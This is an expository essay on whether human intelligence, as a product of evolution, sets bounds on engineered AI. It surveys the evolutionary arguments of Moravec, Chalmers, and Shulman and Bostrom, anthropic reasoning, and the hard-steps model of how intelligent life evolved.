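# Does evolved human intelligence set a bound on what engineered AI can achieve?

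## In what senses could human intelligence be a bound on AI?

Human intelligence is a product of biological evolution, whereas artificial intelligence (AI) consists of computer systems that people engineer to do things that otherwise take human thought, such as holding a conversation, writing software or proving a theorem. The human brain is the only undisputed example of an intelligence that can turn to almost any subject. Researchers have therefore used the brain, and the evolutionary process behind it, as a point of comparison when judging how hard such an intelligence is to build, what resources it must use and how far it could go. Some also infer limits from this comparison. "Limit" or "bound" can mean at least four different things here, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

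### Natural selection and engineering

Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace announced the idea of natural selection in 1858. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin later reduced it to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. In one of Darwin's examples, wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and leave more cubs, which inherit the long legs, so the trait spreads. Many rounds of this can build a complicated organ. Darwin argued that a light-sensitive patch could become an eye through a long series of small improvements, with nobody designing it.

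Evolution has no foresight. New variants come from mutations, which are random changes in genes that arise regardless of what an animal needs. *Engineering is evolution* (Castle, Stock and Gorochowski, 2024) cites the Luria–Delbrück experiment on bacteria, which suggested that populations adapt through mutations that some members already carry. Natural selection also cannot favor a trait that is harmful now because it would be useful later. If small early wings had put their owners at a disadvantage, powered flight might never have followed. *Comparative Biologists and Aerospace Engineers* (Wong, Baliga and Harvey, 2026) cites studies of growing birds which suggest that such wings were useful for something else before they allowed flight.

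Natural selection also favors traits that do better than the existing alternatives under current conditions, even if much better ones are possible. Darwin wrote in an 1857 letter that living things are "not perfect, only perfect enough to struggle with their competitors". Even an impressive organ may therefore be far from the best possible one, which is a reason for caution about treating the brain as a limit.

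An engineer starts from a stated goal. Wong and her co-authors use the design of an aircraft wing as an example. The designer chooses the quantities to vary (say, span and area), the result to improve (say, fuel burn) and the constraints to respect. The designer then computes how a first design performs, and keeps changing it and recomputing until further changes bring almost no improvement. The designer can jump from one design to a very different one without building anything workable in between. The designer can also learn from a failed design, whereas an animal that dies before breeding passes on nothing.

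Engineers also borrow ideas, so a technology can have many parents, whereas a family tree of animals mostly branches. *Modelling the Evolution of Programming Languages* (2015) therefore recommends tracing inventions with networks instead of trees. Patents record some of this borrowing, because applicants must cite the earlier patents they build on. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* reviews work by Youn and colleagues, who found that the share of patents combining two or more earlier ones has risen since 1870, and that such combinations are now much more common than other inventions.

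Scholars disagree about how deep the contrast between engineering and evolution goes. The biologist François Jacob wrote that an engineer follows a plan and foresees the product, while natural selection is more like a tinkerer who makes something workable out of whatever is lying around. The psychologist Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, thinks this overstates engineers' foresight. He cites the violin as one example. A study of 470 instruments traced how the round openings of tenth-century fiddles slowly became the f-shaped holes of the great Italian makers, which give a more powerful sound. The pace of change was consistent with small copying errors and the survival of the better-sounding results, which would not require any maker to have had the final shape in mind.

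Castle and his co-authors put both views on one scale by describing every method of design as variation and selection. They calculate how many variants a method can try by multiplying the number tested at once by the number of rounds. Knowledge reduces the number of trials needed. For example, a promoter, the short stretch of DNA that switches a gene on, has about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, so nobody could find the best one by blind trial. A biologist who already knows which parts of the sequence matter may need only a handful of attempts. Yet about a tenth of random sequences 100 letters long show some promoter activity, so blind trial works if some activity is enough. On this account, evolution and engineering differ in how much knowledge guides the search, and the number of trials a problem needs also depends on how good the answer has to be.

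### General AI, training and FLOP

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that can do most economically valuable work. Some researchers survey experts about machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. A stricter definition requires a system to equal the best professionals at virtually everything cognitive. The choice of definition greatly affects forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. Claims about "human-level" AI therefore need to specify which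 humans and which tasks they mean.

Developers train AI systems rather than writing knowledge into them line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed a model (the trainable core of the system) billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and adjust it until it captures the patterns in them. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones. Running the finished model takes additional computation every time somebody uses it.

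The usual measure of this work is the FLOP, or "floating-point operation". One FLOP is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for very large and very small quantities. A count of FLOP gives the total amount of work, while FLOP per second gives the rate at which a machine does it. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) gives the example of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for one day, or 86,400 seconds, and so does 86,400 times 10¹⁵ FLOP in total. Many authors write "FLOPS", with a capital S, for the rate.

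A supercomputer that runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second does in one second what would take a person doing one calculation a second more than 30 billion years, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The promise of exascale computing*. Everyone on Earth working together at that pace would need about four years, according to MIT Technology Review's *The US may have just pulled even with China in the race* (2018). The largest training run in the public records of the research institute Epoch AI, that of the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the same supercomputer about 16 years.

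Brains do not do floating-point arithmetic, so any figure for a brain in FLOP is a rough conversion, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out. The figure depends on what one assumes a nerve cell computes.

### Four claims in one word

Two of the four claims concern what a mind can do, and two concern what it costs.

The most modest claim is the existence proof. Human brains exist and are made of ordinary matter, so a physical system can have human-level intelligence. Wong and her co-authors reason in the same way about flying animals, which they call a "proof of concept" for whatever the animals can do. To reject the existence proof, one has to hold that human thought depends on something beyond the physical brain. But the proof is weak, because it leaves open the possibility that only living tissue can have this intelligence, or that engineers will never find the right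 arrangement.

Human intelligence could also set an upper limit on the computation needed to create general AI. Evolution produced human intelligence with a finite number of animals over a finite time, and so with a finite amount of computation, if we translate the activity of their nervous systems into arithmetic. If engineers could, as a last resort, imitate the relevant parts of this process, and if evolution did not simply get lucky, then creating general AI need not take more computation than evolution used. Even then, the limit may be too high to matter in practice, because it could be more computation than any company or government could ever buy.

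A third claim is that the brain sets an efficiency floor, meaning the least energy, computation or data with which human-level intelligence can run and learn. A machine might need less of one of these than the brain does and far more of another. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes an estimate of how far better software could reduce the computation that AI requires. One of its approaches compares two estimates by researchers writing for the funder Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra put the work of a human brain over its first 30 years at about 10²⁴ FLOP, and Tom Davidson's median estimate for training general AI was 10³⁶. If the brain marks the minimum, better software could reduce the computation by at most a factor of a trillion. *GATE* uses a far smaller factor, 100,000, and describes it as highly speculative.

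Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as much computation as Cotra's figure for the brain. That doesn't test whether the brain's figure is a floor, because a machine can use more than the minimum, whatever the minimum is. Only a machine that used less computation than a person to learn as much would disprove the floor. Natural selection gives little reason to expect the brain to be exactly at the minimum, since a brain only had to be good enough for its owner to survive and breed. Support for the floor has to come from evidence about brains and computers themselves.

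The ability ceiling is the strongest claim of the four. It holds that no mind, evolved or built, can exceed human ability, whatever resources are used. Nobody defends this for arithmetic, so the version worth debating is about general ability. The history of natural selection doesn't guarantee this bound either, because the best mind that has evolved so far on one planet need not be the best possible.

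Flight shows how far these claims can come apart. Picture an engineer in 1850 who has only pigeons to go by. The pigeons settle that something heavier than air can fly, and they leave the other three questions open. Flying machines might turn out to take more effort to develop than evolution spent on birds, while the best of them fly faster than a pigeon and on less energy. In that case the existence proof is true and the other three claims are false. Alternatively:

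- The machines are cheap to develop and outdo the pigeon in both speed and thrift. Of the three further claims, only the cost ceiling holds.
- Development costs more than evolution spent and the machines are faster than any pigeon, but every one of them burns more energy over the same trip. Only the efficiency floor holds.
- Development costs more than evolution spent and some machines fly on less energy than a pigeon, but none ever flies faster. Only the ability ceiling holds.

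One of these senses depends on another, because accepting an upper limit on the resources needed to build something means accepting that it can exist. In the history of flight, whether machines outperform animals depends on which ability is compared. Airliners are far faster than birds, but Wong and her co-authors report that aircraft still struggle to match the quick, precise control of flying animals. Hawkmoths, for example, time the muscle signals for complex maneuvers to within a thousandth of a second.

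### Two opposed intuitions

Much of the disagreement about AI and evolution comes from two simple ideas. The first is that if evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, clever engineers should be able to do so too. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom attribute this idea to several earlier authors. The second is that engineers must understand intelligence to design it deliberately, whereas evolution produced it without any understanding.

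The first intuition is the core of the argument from evolution, which infers what engineers can do from what natural selection did. The second leads to the theory-first view, on which engineers must understand intelligence before they can build it. A supporter of the theory-first view can accept the existence proof but disputes the cost ceiling. She can argue that the resources evolution used are no evidence of what a project will need if it depends on understanding that engineers don't yet have. Neither intuition bears on the efficiency floor or the ability ceiling. If Castle and his co-authors are right that knowledge and trials can substitute for each other, the two sides disagree about how much understanding engineers need, given the number of trials they can run.

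## How does the argument from evolution to AI work?

Defenders of the argument from evolution differ in how they reason from the fact that natural selection produced human intelligence to what engineers could achieve, and the argument's strength depends on that inference.

### Moravec and the comparison with flight

An early version comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, which drew much of its evidence from animals. On his account, the last common ancestor of people and octopuses was something like a hydra, with two layers of cells and a simple net of nerves. Both lines later developed large brains and image-forming eyes independently. He describes a filmed octopus that found a lobster in a corked fishbowl. After probing the bowl and retreating several times, it gripped the bowl and the cork with its tentacles and pulled. He also reports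 that crows can recognize the number of objects in a group without counting for up to seven objects, compared with three or four for people, and that birds learn with regions of the forebrain that mammals don't have. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he wrote that nature had invented high intelligence "not once, but several times". But none of these animals has anything like human technology or science, so this evidence can't show that the step from their intelligence to ours was easy.

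Moravec also proposed an explanation for how a process with limited time could find such complicated designs. A device with 20 parts and ten options for each part has 10²⁰ possible designs, far too many to test. If a builder can perfect four sub-assemblies of five parts separately, each takes at most 10⁵ trials, or 400,000 in all, plus a much smaller number to fit the four together. Evolution worked in stages like this when it built cells out of proteins and animals out of cells, and engineers can do the same. This reduces the number of trials only if the builder can tell whether a sub-assembly is good before the whole device exists.

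In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), he drew a general rule from this. If a device is too difficult for our technology to design, we shouldn't expect to find it in nature, and whatever we do find in nature can't be impossibly difficult to design. That rule is very close to the conclusion he wanted. It assumes that engineers search for designs at least as well as evolution does, which a skeptic about AI would dispute.

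Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone had built an aircraft. Flight was very difficult with a weak engine, as Samuel Langley found with his steam-powered machines, but with enough power even something shaped as poorly as a roof shingle will fly. Once engineers had a clumsy airplane to experiment on, they could refine the aerodynamics. Moravec thought AI was at the same stage as Langley's machines, because he estimated that the computers of 1976 were about a million times less powerful than a human nervous system.

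His adviser, the computer scientist John McCarthy, replied within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). McCarthy saw no guarantee that existing ideas in AI would produce human-level intelligence, even on machines a billion times more powerful. He also suspected that existing computers would be sufficient if somebody could program them well enough. Human intelligence can't settle this disagreement, since it shows only that some combination of computing power and programming works.

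The analogy with flight also tests a common reason for pessimism about AI, that evolution took a very long time to produce intelligence. The time evolution took to produce flight was a poor guide to how long engineers would need. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* describes a skeptic about aircraft who points out that evolution took billions of generations to produce birds, and suggests that engineers may have to evolve their flying machines too, adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes. Engineers didn't have to do this. Still, flight is only one case, and people choose it as an example because it worked out.

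In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected machines to equal people within forty years. His later paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) argued mainly from the growth of computing power. When the economist Robin Hanson asked him, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), why faster computers should be what drives progress in AI, Moravec appealed to evolution. He argued that natural selection had produced intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", including failures, and that technology had already made much of the same progress. He concluded that a feasible amount of trial and error should be enough for engineers to produce it too.

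Moravec's figure of 10¹⁸ is hard to interpret because he didn't explain what he counted. It can't include every animal that ever lived, since Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 10¹⁹ insects alive today. Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without the number of trials engineers need, how that number depends on the number of researchers, and the cost of each trial.

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec described a plan to repeat evolution in the marketplace. Each generation of robots would have to succeed commercially, as each generation of our ancestors had to survive, and the plan needed "no great theories or insights". The selection could be harsh, since customers rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. It's less clear that customers would select for general intelligence, because people buying floor-cleaning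 robots would choose them for how well they clean floors.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the argument in a form that makes it easier to see what an opponent has to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human. The argument has two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did that, we can produce AI before long.

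He concludes that there will be AI before long (within centuries), "absent defeaters". Defeaters are things that stop people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a decision to prevent the research.

Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that evolution shows human-level intelligence is attainable, even by a process that starts with no intelligence or forethought. People have both, so in principle they should be able to achieve the same result much faster. He regards this as a prima facie case, meaning one that stands unless someone gives a good reason against it.

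He then considers how somebody might resist the argument. A superior intelligence might have intervened in evolution, or some process in it might not have been mechanical. The history might be too complicated for us ever to duplicate, or evolution might have needed an enormous amount of luck. He answers by inserting the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises. Somebody who believes in divine intervention or extraordinary luck must now reject the first premise instead of the second. This doesn't refute them, but it makes it clearer where they disagree. The first premise is also no longer a plain fact of biology, because it now includes the claim that evolution wasn't extraordinarily lucky.

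I think the objection about a complicated history still applies after the rewording, because a history can be mechanical and free of miracles and still be enormously complicated.

The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky pressed this point, and Chalmers answered him in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). He wrote that engineers don't need to copy the whole history; they only need to find some process, perhaps a quite different one, that also produces an intelligent system. He admitted he had no decisive argument that such a process would be simple enough to run within centuries, though he would be surprised if it weren't.

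The worries about complexity and luck led Chalmers to give evolution a "secondary role". He now relied mainly on brain emulation, the idea that we will be able to simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behavior. That argument starts from an existing brain, so it doesn't depend on how much luck it took for evolution to produce one.

### Two arguments in one

Chalmers's second premise goes from what evolution produced to what engineers can produce in a single step. Shulman and Bostrom divide that step and get two different arguments, depending on whether engineers are assumed to imitate evolution.

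In the argument from problem difficulty, evolution's success is only a sign that the problem is manageable:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution to produce.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably build it before too long.

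In a "non-hard" world, small improvements lead fairly smoothly from the first nervous systems to human brains, so most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the contrasting world, evolution needs extraordinary luck to get there, and Shulman and Bostrom use the illustration that it succeeds on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the first two premises and replaces the others with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the relevant selection that led to us. A genetic algorithm is a program that imitates natural selection. It starts with a population of candidate designs, scores each one on a test, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. If the claim about computers is true, engineers could get human-level intelligence by running such a program, even if they never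 found a better method.

### Testing the premises

Everyone in this debate accepts that human intelligence evolved, but both arguments also need the disputed premise that its evolution was non-hard. We can't infer this premise from our own existence, because any beings who ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve will find that evolution produced them, however unlikely that was. If the premise is false, evolution's success doesn't show that the problem is easy, and a genetic algorithm might have to simulate a vast number of planets before intelligence evolved on one of them.

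We can't learn how good engineers are from the history of animals. Shulman and Bostrom point out that support for the step from evolution to engineers would have to come from outside the evolutionary argument, for instance from evidence that human problem-solving is improving or that AI researchers are good at finding clever new methods. They leave open whether such optimism is justified. Without such support, anyone making the argument assumes much of what they are trying to prove.

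Evolution's record is most useful for predicting AI if engineers can usually solve the problems that evolution solves easily but can't count on solving the rest. If they could solve, within a century, even problems that evolution solves on only one in a trillion planets with life, we would expect them to build AI whether or not intelligence evolves easily, and we could drop evolution from the argument. If instead they often fail at things evolution does on almost every planet with life, learning that intelligence evolves easily would tell us little about their chances of building AI.

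There is some evidence that engineers are in this middle range or above it. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are relatively easy for a modern civilization but not for evolution. He treats evolution's success as an upper bound on a problem's difficulty, and expects planning and theory to bring the difficulty for people well below that bound. He also notes that the speed-up may vary from problem to problem, which matters a great deal if it is small for intelligence.

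Robots are a less encouraging case. A mouse has no trouble finding its way around a building, but after decades of work, the best self-navigating robots of the 1990s could only sometimes go for days in office corridors without getting confused, according to Moravec. He blamed weak computers, and a problem that is "not extremely difficult" could still take decades of failed attempts to solve. But the example does show that engineers may be slow to reproduce an ability that evolved easily.

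Shulman and Bostrom grant the last premise of the argument from problem difficulty, that engineers will probably do what isn't extremely difficult for them. The premise still has exceptions, because people might be able to build human-level AI but decide not to. This is why Chalmers needs his clause about defeaters.

The premise about computers is the weakest. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that a straightforward simulation of the nervous systems in our evolutionary past would be infeasible even after another century of steady progress in computing. Engineers could skip some steps, such as evolving the chemistry that powers a cell, because computers run on electricity. But Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether such shortcuts would cut the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵, and they doubt that the reduction would be enough.

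The same premise also assumes that selection would work as well in a computer as it did in nature. A skeptic could argue that general intelligence evolves only in a world much like that of our ancestors, which would take a lot of computing power to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. That is plausible, but they offer no experimental evidence for it.

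If the claim about computers fails, one can still use the argument from problem difficulty. The drawback is that this argument relies on a judgment about engineers' talents instead of a quantity that someone might one day calculate.

Even a reader who finds every premise likely should be less confident in the conclusion. Suppose she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that intelligence was non-hard for evolution. If it was, she gives a 70 percent chance that engineers can produce it too, and if they can, a 90 percent chance that they will. Multiplying these gives the conclusion a probability of about 50 percent. This is a minimum, because engineers might also succeed if one of the premises were false, for example by emulating a brain.

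### What follows if every premise is true

If all the premises of either argument hold, human-level AI is feasible before long, but neither argument gives a date. Someone who accepts every premise could expect it in twenty years or in two hundred. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at more than one half. He was more cautious about shorter periods because of the history of AI research, where he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms. To get a date of 2010 from evolution, Moravec also had to assume that technology was passing through evolution's stages at a steady rate.

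Evolution's success suggests that a genetic algorithm is one possible way to produce intelligence, but there may be much easier ones, so the conclusion leaves open which method engineers should use. Chalmers also lists brain emulation, machine learning and writing the program by hand, and doubts only the last. Because he measures intelligence by behavior, a system could satisfy his conclusion without being conscious.

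Showing that AI can exceed human intelligence takes a further premise. Chalmers argues that people will probably create AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, and neither is brain emulation on its own, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain. Machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, because engineers can improve the algorithm and run it for longer. An opponent could reply that human brains are already at a limit, or that there is no easy way to get from minds like ours to better ones. Chalmers finds these replies implausible, but someone who holds them can still accept the whole argument from evolution.

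## Could human intelligence have been a lucky accident?

Both versions of the argument from evolution assume that human intelligence wasn't extraordinarily hard to evolve. For most traits, we can check this kind of assumption by looking at what evolution has produced on Earth. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so the sonar of bats and dolphins is evidence that it isn't. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman points out that we can't reason this way about intelligence, because intelligent creatures will always find intelligence on their own planet.

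Observers will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet whether it arises on one in ten planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This makes it hard to estimate from our own case how likely intelligence was to evolve. The bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because observers only see worlds that produced observers. A lottery winner who has only met other winners would have the same trouble estimating the odds from her acquaintances.

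### Two assumptions about observers

Philosophers disagree about what people should infer from their own existence, and Shulman and Bostrom compare the two leading views. The Self-Sampling Assumption holds that you should reason as if you were a randomly chosen observer from your reference class, the group you count yourself part of, such as all humans or all evolved intelligent beings. Some philosophers add the Self-Indication Assumption, which holds that your existence is a reason to favor hypotheses on which many observers exist.

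A thought experiment shows the difference. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each in their own numbered room. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, housed the same way. You are one of the people he creates. He explains the experiment to everyone, and you see that the number on your door is 10 or lower. What is the chance that the coin landed heads?

With self-sampling alone, you start at 50 percent, because there would be people in your position either way. Then you learn that your room is one of the first ten. A random person would certainly be in one of those rooms after heads, but would have only a 1 in 100 chance of being there after tails. Heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, which gives it a probability of 100/101, or about 99 percent.

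If you add self-indication, you start by thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Your room number then favors heads by the same factor, so the two cancel and you end at 50 percent. Shulman mentions betting as one motive for this reasoning. If everybody bets on tails at even odds before learning their room number, tails produces a thousand winning bets and heads only ten losing ones.

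Self-sampling leaves open how easily intelligence evolves. If your reference class is evolved intelligent beings, every member will find that evolution produced it, however rare such beings are. Self-indication all but settles the question. There are 10⁹⁹⁹ times as many civilizations if intelligence arises on one planet in ten as there are if it arises on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so someone who began undecided between these hypotheses should now think the first 10⁹⁹⁹ times as likely. Fossil and genetic evidence could hardly outweigh that. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the other evidence favored extremely rare intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a supporter of self-indication should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't so rare.

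Self-indication doesn't favor the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, though. It favors hypotheses on which many observers see what we see, which is a planet where intelligence took 4.5 billion years to appear and a sky with no sign of other civilizations. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, fewer civilizations would appear as late as ours did. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not nearly as rare as one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

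Many people think this is far too much to learn from merely existing. Bostrom's best-known objection is the "presumptuous philosopher". In this thought experiment, physicists are about to test two theories, one of which implies a larger universe with a trillion times as many observers. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the larger universe is already a trillion times as likely. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, adds that almost no experiment could change the philosopher's mind, since the chance that somebody botched or faked the result is much greater than one in a trillion.

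In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion, provided that the two theories seemed about equally likely to begin with. If someone proposes that every planet has an absurdly large number of copies on "other planes", he thinks we should give the theory such a tiny initial probability that the extra observers don't rescue it. This reply doesn't weaken self-indication here, because the idea that intelligence evolves easily isn't absurd. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* finds no compelling evidence for self-indication, apart from its usefulness in blocking an unwelcome argument that humanity will soon die out.

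Self-sampling also has a weakness, because its answer can depend on the reference class. If yours contains only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, you learn nothing about the coin from your room number. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose a method that they think largely avoids this problem. They ask how likely it is that a particular person, Alice, exists and is picked in a random draw from all observers. If there are M observers, the chance that one of them is Alice is proportional to M, and the chance of drawing her if she exists is 1/M. M cancels out, so her existence is no reason to believe that the population is large. She learns only that the universe produced at least one observer.

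If there are N suitable planets and observers arise on each with probability p, the chance of at least one observer somewhere is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For a million planets, this is almost 100 percent if p is one in ten and 63 percent if p is one in a million, so our existence barely distinguishes between those two cases. But it would be overwhelming evidence against a p of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, unless the universe has something like 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets. The most extreme version of the lucky accident therefore requires an unimaginably large universe. Versions that require less luck remain possible, and to judge them we have to look at what happened on Earth.

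### Clever animals on other branches

Some of Earth's history, such as Shulman and Bostrom's example of animal sonar, didn't have to happen for us to be here. Suppose you think it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1 percent of planets with observers like us or on all of them. Under self-sampling, finding sonar on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first. The same reasoning applies to intelligence in animals that aren't our ancestors, such as octopuses, because we would exist even if they weren't intelligent.

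The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. The line that led to crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and the elephants' line about 100 million years ago. Octopuses, crows, ravens and elephants all use tools. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If evolving such abilities from that wormlike ancestor had taken extraordinary luck, we would expect to find them only among our own ancestors and close relatives.

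This is good evidence, but it has gaps. Animals that behave alike may have brains that work differently, and the octopus's kind of intelligence might not be able to develop much further. Similarly, chess programs beat people at chess, but making one better at chess would not turn it into a general AI. The animals also all inherited any lucky features of their common ancestor, a worm. Eyes evolved separately in many lines of animals, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Some equally obscure feature of the worm might have made large, intelligent brains possible later, and evolution might have needed great luck to find it.

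The evidence also covers only abilities well short of human intelligence, which no other living species has. Our being alone would suggest that such intelligence is hard to evolve if we could expect other species to have reached it too, but Shulman and Bostrom suspect that the first species to do so usually prevents others from following. Humans have taken over the role of dominant tool-user and caused mass extinctions. Most civilizations might therefore be alone on their planets even if intelligence like theirs evolves easily.

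### Locks, planets and time

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligence is rare. Mills, Macalady and colleagues trace his reasoning in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025). Carter assumed the Sun would be stable for about 10 billion years, and people appeared roughly halfway through that period. He saw no connection between how fast life evolves and how long a star burns, so intelligence could typically take far less time to evolve than the Sun's lifetime, far more, or about the same by coincidence.

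If intelligence typically evolved in far less time than a star lasts, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it typically took far longer, most planets would never produce intelligence, and the few that did would tend to take a good part of their star's lifetime, as Earth did. Carter thought it implausible that the two times would happen to be similar, so he concluded that intelligence typically takes far longer and that it evolved on Earth against the odds. He attributed this to a small number of hard steps, evolutionary transitions that are each expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable.

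Hanson illustrates the consequences with a lock-picker who has an hour to open five locks, one after another, by trial and error. With unlimited time, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Nearly every attempt fails, and you hear only about the successes. In one success, the times are roughly 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. You can pick out the two easy locks, but the other three look equally hard, although their average times range from 1 to 100 hours. Even a lock with an average time of a million years would open in 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts.

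This happens because a hard lock has a tiny, nearly constant chance of opening in any minute. Making the lock harder reduces the number of people who succeed but barely changes when they succeed. Hanson reports in *New Hard Steps Results* that the statistician David Aldous extended this result to histories with many branching paths.

The mathematics is short. Suppose there are n hard steps, and that r₁, r₂ and so on are the chances per billion years of taking each one, once the steps before it are complete. The chance of finishing all of them by time t is then approximately r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ × tⁿ/n!. To find how early the successful planets finish, we divide this by the same expression for the whole habitable period, T. The r's cancel, which leaves:

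P(done by t, given done by T) = (t/T)ⁿ

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so T is 5.6 billion years. If seven hard steps stand between a lifeless planet and intelligence, the fraction of successful planets that finish as early as Earth did is (4.5/5.6)⁷, or a little over 21 percent. The fraction is 80 percent for one hard step, 52 percent for three, just over 1 percent for twenty, and about three in ten billion for a hundred.

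If the model is right, our history therefore can't have contained hundreds of separate strokes of great luck. Carter originally allowed one or two hard steps. Later estimates of Earth's habitable period were much shorter, which allows more hard steps, and he reconsidered the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

However, the formula limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was. The r's cancel whether they are small or almost zero, so a single step that succeeds on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would fit Earth's timing as well as one that succeeds on one planet in a hundred.

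### Hard steps or a slow planet?

Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They examine the five candidates that other researchers propose most often: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have arisen only once, which biologists usually take as a sign that it was unlikely.

Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for this. Rival lineages may have died out and left no trace. About 100 million years ago, for example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* took in photosynthetic bacteria and began to turn them into part of its cells, as the ancestors of plants had done more than a billion years ago. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*. If they had died out in the distant past, nobody would know that this had happened twice. The first lineage to make a breakthrough may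 also have filled the available space and kept later ones out.

Mills and colleagues argue that people arrived late because the planet developed slowly. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9 percent of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals need oxygen too, and probably couldn't have appeared in the first half of Earth's history. On this view, each transition came fairly soon after conditions allowed it. If so, Carter was wrong to assume that nothing could have held up an easy process for billions of years. Mills and colleagues say they have found a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but have not disproved it.

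Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025), replied that any one of these transitions might well have waited for the right conditions, but that the overall pattern would then be a remarkable coincidence. The gaps between the transitions are roughly equal to one another and to the time Earth has left. The hard-steps model explains both facts. Hanson also asked why the sky looks empty if nothing in our past was unlikely.

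The even spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. The longest gap between the five candidates is two to three times the shortest. In the model, only the average gaps are equal, and the gaps on any one planet can differ a great deal, so the model doesn't strongly predict a fairly regular history. Some researchers also use even spacing as a test when choosing candidates, so it is less surprising that theirs are evenly spaced. The empty sky is hard to explain if our history didn't require luck, but the explanation could lie in our future, for instance if civilizations seldom survive long enough to spread.

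*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) combines the two accounts. In the plain model, the last of n hard steps comes on average after a fraction n/(n + 1) of the habitable period. People appeared after about 0.8 of it, which fits four steps. But some steps may have become possible only long after the step before. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved about half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air, and complex cells evolved at least a billion years before the changes that allowed large animals to evolve. If the delays total 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls to two or three hard steps, including the one that produced people.

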